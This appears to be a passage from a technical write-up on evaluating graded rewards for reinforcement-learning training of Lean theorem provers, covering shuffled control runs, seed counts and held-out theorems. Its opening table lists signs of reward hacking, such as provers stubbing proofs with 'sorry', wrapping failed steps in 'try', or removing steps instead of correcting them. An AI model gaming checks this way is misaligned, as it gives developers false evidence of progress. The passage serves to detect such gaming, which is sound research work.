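| `sorry` and `try` in failed proofs | Both become more common, and the wrapped steps change no goals | Stubs and quiet failures |
| First-attempt pass rate | Falls while success after repair rises | Planted errors, or useful outlines |
| Error types before and after repair | Failed tactics become "unsolved goals" | The prover removes or wraps steps instead of correcting them |
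| Error types before and after repair | Parse errors or timeouts increase | One message hides the others |

Each pattern can have a harmless cause. For example, as a prover improves, its near misses become accepted proofs, so the remaining failures may have more errors on average. Tracking a fixed set of theorems and reporting successes and failures separately makes such changes easier to interpret.

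The developer should also repeat the edit test on fresh attempts during training. A score that works well on the starting model's failures may work badly on the proofs the model learns to write later.

### Comparing with a binary reward

The most direct way to test whether a graded reward helps is to train one prover with it and another with a binary reward. Both runs should use the same starting model, theorems, group size, training settings and total compute, including time spent running Lean.

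A third run, with the graded scores shuffled at random among the failed attempts in each group, would help to explain any gain. Shuffling breaks ties just as often and produces advantages of the same size, but each score is now unrelated to the attempt that receives it. If the shuffled run does as well as the graded one, the error messages did not cause the improvement.

Liu and colleagues compared two training runs that both used about 5 million generated tokens, the same seed and the same order of questions, and differed only in the strengthened citation penalty. The stricter reward improved citation precision by 2.0 points on average. But the model had cited an unretrieved document in only 18 of 58,368 training attempts, so the penalty hardly ever applied. Because each reward was run with only one seed, much of the gain could be variation between runs. The result also shows that a model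 may rarely use a loophole found by editing.

Several training seeds are essential because changing a prover's reward often improves results by less than two percentage points. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, five runs per reward give a 95 per cent interval of about ±1.5 points around the difference between two rewards. Sixteen runs per reward would narrow it to about ±0.7.

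Measuring how much results vary with training requires separate training runs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reports averages over five seeds at equal numbers of attempts, which is a good standard for comparing search methods. But its provers stay fixed, so the spread across seeds (0.5 points in one miniF2F result) does not include variation from training.

The final comparison should use theorems that were not used for training or for choosing a checkpoint. It should report the audited pass rate at small and large numbers of attempts. It should also give separate results for theorems on which every attempt by the starting model failed, because a graded reward should help most there.
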